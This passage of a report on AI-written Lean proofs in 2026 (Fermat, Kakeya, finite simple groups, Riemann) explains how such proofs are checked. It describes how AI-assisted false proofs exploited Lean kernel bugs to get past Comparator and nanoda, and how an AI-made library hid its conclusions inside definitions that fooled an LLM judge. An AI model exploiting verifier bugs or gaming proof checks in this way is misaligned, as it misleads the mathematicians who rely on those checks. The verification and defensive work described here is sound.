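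The main theorem can also include an assumption in its statement. The team's theorem has the form "if a certain estimate holds, then the Kakeya conjecture is true in three dimensions". The estimate is a hypothesis, so it does not appear in the axiom listing, which shows only Lean's three standard axioms. The released version adds another team's formal proof of the estimate, which removes the condition.

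Such assumptions can be much harder to see in a library without human review. In 2026 Meta published Atlas, an AI-made formalisation of large parts of 26 textbooks. Asher and colleagues report that experts found serious faults within hours. Some definitions had lost their content, and some theorems had their conclusions built into the definitions of the objects they described. To illustrate, if the definition of a "tame function" includes a proof that the function is bounded, then the theorem that tame functions are bounded takes one line to prove and establishes nothing. A language model that judged the library had given a tautological reduction five out of five.

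Automatic judges can still help. Asher and colleagues cite a test on 227 university textbook statements that accepted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models both judged it faithful. For one agent, the share of translations that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share accepted. The test matched the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of audited cases.

### A checked theorem with an unchecked argument

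When Lean accepts a theorem, the proof in the accompanying paper may still be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding any Lean proof of a statement that someone has already translated from faithfully translating a whole text, including its arguments. A model can succeed at the first task by changing the argument, as Aristotle did when it corrected its own informal proof of an olympiad problem while writing it in Lean.

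Their main example is OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem if its formal statement is faithful, but Lean has not checked the written argument, which matters to mathematicians who want to reuse it.

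A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and Bastounis and colleagues also prove that this is harder than deciding whether a computer program ever stops (the halting problem). No program can therefore translate every possible text correctly, but the proof doesn't establish how often people or models translate an ordinary paper correctly.

### Does the code compile?

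Anyone can test whether code compiles, but a large project needs a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in an isolated environment because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

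A successful build can also mislead. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who believe they have proved something, includes checking that the build covers the file with the main theorem. Lean reports no errors in a file that the build leaves out, because it never checks that file.

Whether a proof compiles can also depend on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled in Lean 4.36.0 because changes in versions 4.33.0 and 4.35.0 had broken some of their proof steps, though the theorems were still true. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for readers named the Lean version to use.

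### A false proof that the axiom listing exposes

Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark next to a proved theorem. According to the Lean manual, the mark means that the kernel accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The mark still appears if one of those axioms is false.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published an example in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. A screenshot shows a very short "proof" of the theorem with the blue marks. The company found the underlying fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review.

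The proof uses `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a compiled program and trusts the result. This is convenient for large calculations, but the kernel does not repeat the calculation, so Lean records the result as an additional axiom. For one low-level string operation, the compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's logical definition. Together, the two answers give a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

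The kernel worked correctly here, since the conclusion does follow from a false axiom. Running `#print axioms` reveals the problem by listing the three standard axioms and a fourth that `native_decide` created. A Lean developer proposed a fix for part of the fault about 90 minutes after the report, and the team adopted it within about three hours. Another developer removed the remaining mismatch between the code and the definition after five days.

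The list of axioms has to cover only the theorem in question. Artificial Wasteland found that `lake check`, a newer Lean command, prints one list for everything it checks, including Lean's own basic library, so the list included all three standard axioms even for a theorem that uses none of them.

### Two kernel bugs in one week

A kernel bug is more serious, because it can let Lean accept a false theorem with a clean list of axioms. Lean fixed two such bugs in July 2026. Exploiting either one required a metaprogram (a program inside a Lean file that builds proofs while the file compiles) designed for that purpose.

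Patrick Hulin found a bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the release notes from Lean (2026) list the fix in version 4.32.1 of July 22. To exploit the bug, a metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where a hostile program already has simpler ways to interfere. Comparator, Lean's tool for judging untrusted proofs, runs such code separately, so the bug did not affect it.

The second bug did get past Comparator, according to the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026). It came to light through an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar published on July 25 and which contained no `sorry`. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

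According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel skipped a check on part of certain definitions of new data types. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug because an earlier stage of the program made the same check. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day.

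Kumar's disproof also passed an outdated copy of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. That copy did not have the official kernel's bug, but it had a different one, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since a false proof had to get past two programs, but that users need current versions of both.

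Checking a proof with a second kernel helps less if that kernel's code is based on the first's. Lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's kernel written in Lean, copied the official kernel's treatment of such definitions and had the same bug.

### Is the kernel too large?

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, blames Lean's design for its soundness bugs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean and Rocq build too much into their kernels, including the rules for defining new data types and recursive functions. Isabelle constructs these from a few basic axioms. This takes much more work, but the code that does it is outside the kernel, so a mistake there cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

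He also doubts the value of storing proof terms for other programs to recheck. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel, and nanoda had just missed this one.

De Moura's account, published two days later, gives a partial answer. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the Lean kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. None of them came to light through a false theorem that anyone had believed. Lean's release notes confirm that some of the bugs also affected Comparator unless the user ran an external checker with it.

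De Moura rejects the suggestion to restrict metaprograms because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory. He argues that the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself, in its own process.

### Comparator and independent kernels

Comparator relies on a challenge file from someone the user trusts. According to Lean's documentation, Comparator compiles the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox and exports both as plain data. It uses this data to check that every definition used in the statement is identical in both files, so a solution cannot keep the wording of a statement while changing what `Even` means. After the axiom and kernel checks, it can also run nanoda if the user asks.

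Comparator would reject the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem if only the three standard axioms were permitted. It would not detect the error in Buzzard's misstated version, because it takes the challenge as given.

The Lean manual treats Comparator with external checkers as the highest standard, needed only where someone may be trying to cheat, such as in competitions with large prizes, markets for proofs, and work by an AI whose aims people cannot trust. This last danger was still theoretical in December 2026. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean's checkers at Lean FRO, reports in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Models' actual failures have mostly been like those in the Kakeya project and Atlas, where the kernel correctly accepted a proof of the wrong statement.

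Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included the command `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of the two newest, con-leche, is written in Lean and has a formal proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A model is a collection of sets in which all the accepted statements hold, so those statements cannot include a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it.

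Con-leche's own proof relies on the official kernel to check it, but this matters only if a bug in the kernel hid a mistake in con-leche. Faults in Lean's compiler could also cause errors, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust. A formal proof shows that this version, con-ron, follows the same procedure, and Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same fault as Lean's.

The extra checking takes con-leche only about 100 seconds on eight threads for Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines. But several projects are much larger, and one has more than 50 million lines. De Moura writes that the current method of exporting a project to external checkers does not scale to that size.

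### What a sound kernel guarantees

Even a perfect kernel only shows that a theorem follows from Lean's axioms and rules. Mathematicians usually work in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with additional axioms. These axioms assert the existence of inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes too large to reach with ZFC's axioms alone.

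Later work showed that Lean is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino and Bresolin, 2026) shows that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore imply a contradiction in a theory that set theorists have studied for decades.

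If Lean is consistent, a Lean proof of a theorem like Fermat's guarantees that the theorem is true. If the theorem were false, there would be numbers a, b, c and n that break it, and Lean could confirm this by calculation. Lean could then prove both the theorem and its negation, which a consistent system cannot do. This argument does not cover every theorem, because some false statements have no counterexample that a calculation can confirm.

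### What people still have to read

People cannot read all the proofs that models now write. Asher and colleagues calculate that an engineer who read ten thousand lines a day would need two months for a project as large as the Kakeya proof, which agents wrote at two to five times that rate. They recommend that people stop routinely reviewing intermediate lemmas and concentrate on the definitions, the main statements and the decision to accept a release.

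This is reasonable for a single theorem, where the kernel checks the rest. A library needs more review, because later projects will build on its definitions and lemmas. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), seven mathematicians and Lean developers, including Avigad and Buzzard, respond to calls to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. They support the goal, but they think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

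## From competition problems to research mathematics

In 2026, agents moved from competition problems to some of the longest proofs in mathematics. They mostly translated published proofs into Lean, including those of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Kakeya conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups. Finding a new proof is a separate task, which a model can do entirely in ordinary language. A few projects both proved a new theorem and wrote the proof in Lean. AlphaProof Nexus did this for nine Erdős problems, and the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, did it for the Riemann hypothesis.

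### Why research theorems need more of the library

Competition problems are about whole numbers, polynomials, inequalities and other objects that Mathlib already defines and has many facts about, so a prover can start on the argument at once. Even lean-eval, whose theorems are much harder, allows only about a page of new definitions per problem.

A research theorem can need new definitions in its statement, its proof or both. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers and powers, but the proof uses modular curves, Galois representations, Hecke algebras, Néron models and other objects that Mathlib lacked. Just stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions.

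A paper can cite the standard facts about modular curves from earlier literature, but in Lean someone has to define the curves and then prove those facts, and the proofs may need further definitions. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is only 129 pages long because it relies on decades of published work.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Wiles's proof is by contradiction. A solution of Fermat's equation would give an unusual elliptic curve (a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation), called the Frey curve. Wiles showed that this curve would correspond to a modular form, a function with many symmetries. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there would be a second modular form, of a kind that does not exist.

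In August 2026, dozens of agents running Claude wrote this argument in Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic, the code has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The run took about six billion output tokens. The agents used a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, rather than a specialised prover.

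The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting automatically generated text, come from these attempts. The run succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's research group at Columbia University. Peng started the project at Anthropic. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the platform's page at Columbia, agents in the early attempts had also duplicated one another's work.

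Prove2Me stores the whole project as a graph of theorem statements, much as LEAP does for a single problem. Work on a statement goes roughly like this:

1. An agent posts the statement in Lean, with a description in ordinary language so that other agents can find it.
2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true as written.
3. An agent proves it, often by assuming simpler statements, which join the graph as open problems.
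4. The platform compiles the proof using only the *statements* of the theorems it relies on, whether or not they have proofs yet.
5. When the last open statement below a theorem has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

The graph shows every agent what is still open, so no agent has to remember the whole project. Step 4 also saves time, because Lean doesn't have to recompile the proofs below a theorem whenever an agent works on it.

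Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. They sometimes commented on priorities, as in Peng's instruction "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents built on a good deal of earlier human work. They followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from two human-led Lean projects, including Kevin Buzzard's at Imperial College London.

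The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem of Barry Mazur. They finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the difficult part. They proved the last open statement at about 10 pm on August 17. Ribet's theorem and the main step of Wiles's argument followed within seconds, as did Fermat's Last Theorem.

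At that point the platform had checked each proof only against the statements it relied on. When a member of the team asked whether the theorem was formalised, a Claude agent recommended saying "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single Lean project. Comparator and the independent kernel nanoda then accepted the proof. The project also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a badly chosen definition inside the proof could not have weakened the result.

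### The Kakeya conjecture, and when guided agents fell behind

A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture is that it must still have dimension three, under a definition of dimension that also applies to very irregular sets. Wang and Zahl proved the conjecture in 2025. The Lean version follows a later, streamlined proof by Guth, Wang and Zahl and has about 650,000 lines.

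The team's main theorem assumes an estimate about sets of thin tubes, so the team could write the rest of the proof without waiting for the estimate to be proved. A separate team from Nankai University and ByteDance proved the estimate in Lean. Lean checks that the second team's theorem satisfies the main theorem's hypothesis, so neither team has to read the other's proof.

From May to early September 2026, mathematicians wrote and reviewed statements in Numina Fuse while its agents proved them. Asher and colleagues, who built Fuse, report that swarms of unmonitored agents eventually became more effective than agents guided by users. For the last 12 days, one researcher directed many agents in parallel outside Fuse, using Claude Opus 5 and the newly released Claude Fable 5.1. This work added about 592,000 lines, of which about 35% were copied from other branches of the project. Asher and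 colleagues put the number of new lines at no more than 288,000, or about 25,000 a day, although subtracting 35% from the total would leave about 385,000. One Fuse session produced roughly 10,000 lines a day on lean-eval problems.

This is weak evidence that supervision slows agents down. The final stage used a newer model and ran many agents at once, the two rates come from different mathematics, and lines of Lean are a poor measure of progress. The agents also inherited most of the project's definitions and main statements from the earlier stage, when people had written and reviewed them. Asher and colleagues draw a narrower lesson about how to organise the plan. Fuse kept its plan in a separate ordinary-language document, which took work to maintain and went out of date. They now expect a graph of Lean statements, like the one in Prove2Me, to work better.

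### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, which do not break down further. The classification of finite simple groups states that each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

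Axiom released a complete Lean proof on October 26, 2026. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines. They gave the agents an initial blueprint, and the project's website credits 31 contributors. People were therefore more closely involved than in the Fermat run.

The classification project is long but uses relatively elementary methods. For that reason, a user of the Lean community's chat server predicted in 2024 that AI could soon do a decent job of it, though the user thought its length made it hopeless for people to attempt. The user contrasted it with Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs a lot of machinery. The user was right about the classification but underestimated how soon agents could also build the machinery for Fermat, which they finished two months earlier.

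Translating the literature exposed many mistakes. Most were minor, such as typing errors and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that a published argument for the theorem was flawed and that their proof takes a different route. The theorem itself is true, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The agents therefore did more than translate, because the proof they were following did not work at every point. Axiom also reports that the project produced a new result in group theory.

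### OpenAI's ten results

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on open problems, each with a Lean proof. One concerns multicolour Ramsey numbers. If every pair among n points is joined by a line in one of k colours, and n is large enough, three of the points must form a triangle of a single colour. The new result shows that the smallest such n grows faster than any exponential function of k. Other results include the existence of non-sofic groups, which had been a central open question in group theory, and a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups and the operator algebras built from them.

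According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its model Astra found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an article by the company noze, notes that the Lean files contain no `sorry` and use only Lean's three standard axioms. The release also includes challenge files for Comparator, so readers can check that the proofs match the stated theorems.

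Formalising can also help a model find a proof. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote many of its recent results in Lean while it was still working them out, and seemed to use the partial proofs to test its hypotheses. Anthropic does not compare this with runs that did not use Lean.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis would give the best possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its predicted value.

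Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and Lean source code, with no paper. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work from an easier setting towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This is much more mathematical direction than anyone gave the Fermat agents, which had a published proof to follow. The code has about 17 million lines and also proves a generalisation to a family of related functions.

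Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published his four questions about AI-written Lean code. On November 21, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative announced that the proof passed all four tests. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report on their statement, gives the details:

- **Statement:** The code proves Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean experts and number theorists had examined long before.
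- **Compilation:** Building the code takes about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Dozens of people built it, and the proof files they exported were identical.
- **Theorem and axioms:** Community members wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche both confirmed that the code proves this statement and that nobody had altered a definition or added an axiom.
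- **Kernel:** Several independent kernels checked the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche took three minutes and 15 seconds.

Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement of "full confidence" in the proof. Mathematicians have often needed months or years to check a proof of this importance. Wiles's reviewers took two months to find the gap in his first version, and he took another year to repair it. This check took a day because Mathlib already had the statement and the kernels could verify the proof.

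### Why are the proofs so long?

Machine-written proofs can be far longer than researchers once expected. Polu and Sutskever estimated in 2020 that a Lean proof is one to three times as long as the text it formalises. Axiom's classification has nearly 2,900 lines of Lean for each page of the original literature, which makes it more than 50 times as long if a printed page has about 50 lines.

Some of the proof's length is waste. About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with human-written Lean. Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and that one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The copying happened because Prove2Me's agents proved each theorem separately. Another 31% of the text, measured in bytes, was generated code that keeps the settings around each proof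 fixed.

A longer proof is just as certain, because nobody has to read the lines that the kernel checks, but it is harder to compile. A clean build of the Fermat project takes almost six hours on a machine as large as the one Anthropic lent Buzzard, so most mathematicians have to rely on the people who ran the check.

### Can anyone read them?

Claude judged the Fermat code unreadable as mathematics. Anthropic had removed the comments before release because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and the small lemmas have machine-generated names. This matters less for Fermat's Last Theorem than for a new result, since anyone who wants to understand the theorem can read the Darmon, Diamond and Taylor account. Anthropic also published a written guide to the Lean proof, and says that a formal proof should not replace an explanation for human readers.

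Mathematicians knew from the Lean certification that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but most could not yet learn why. On November 25, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem.

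People who write a formalisation themselves can gain understanding as well as certainty. Taylor, who formalised his own papers with AI, uses models to check quickly whether a theorem is correct, but he thinks careful human-led work gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it. The author has to find the best way to state the theorem and think about how others might reuse the code.

### Can other projects build on the code?

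Avigad and colleagues, writing about formalising all of mathematics, argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Their example is the formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in higher dimensions. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise these results while a team of mathematicians was already working on them. The team tried to clean up the company's code for the eight-dimensional theorem, then found it easier to discard it and start again, still with help from AI.

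They expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value too, and Buzzard, one of the seven, is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof. One reason is that Claude proved the results of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases that the argument needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. Another is upkeep, since an update from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair.

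Buzzard had also told Anthropic that AI-written formalisations "are now robust enough to be built upon". The two judgements are compatible. The Fermat agents built thousands of theorems on one another's work, which shows that machine-written code can support further machine-written code within one project. It does not show whether people will build on that code in other projects. The Kakeya release is a small example of reuse across projects, since it imports a theorem from another team. Claude suggested that mathematicians could use its work on modular curves and similar objects as a reference while writing general versions for Mathlib.

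Axiom has tried to build for reuse from the start. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, released on November 4, 2026, describes a Lean version of an algebraic geometry reference work of about 7,500 pages. The Lean version has about 16 million lines, and each formal statement carries a permanent label linking it to the original text. Researchers and agents can import the Lean theorems into new proofs, but a month after the release it is too early to tell how many will.

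Avigad and colleagues also argue that the theorems in these examples were never seriously in doubt, so checking them added little. This is true of Fermat's Last Theorem, but less true of the classification, where the check found a faulty argument in a proof that mathematicians had relied on for decades. For the Riemann hypothesis, the check convinced people that the proof was right, which would be valuable even if nobody reused any of the code.

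### What it costs

Anthropic has not said what the Fermat run cost, and the model it used was not on sale. As a rough guide, Asher and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.8 at $25 per million output tokens. At that price, six billion tokens would cost $150,000, or about $5 per theorem in the final proof, excluding input tokens. Avigad and colleagues warn that spending millions of dollars on libraries nobody uses would be a terrible waste.

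Smaller projects can be much cheaper. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. OpenAI estimates that the tokens used to find all ten of its August results would cost about $2,000 in total at the public price of an existing model. This estimate excludes the work of writing the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read the $2,000 as the price of each result and pointed out that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it tried without success. Calculating the average cost of a new theorem would require that number.
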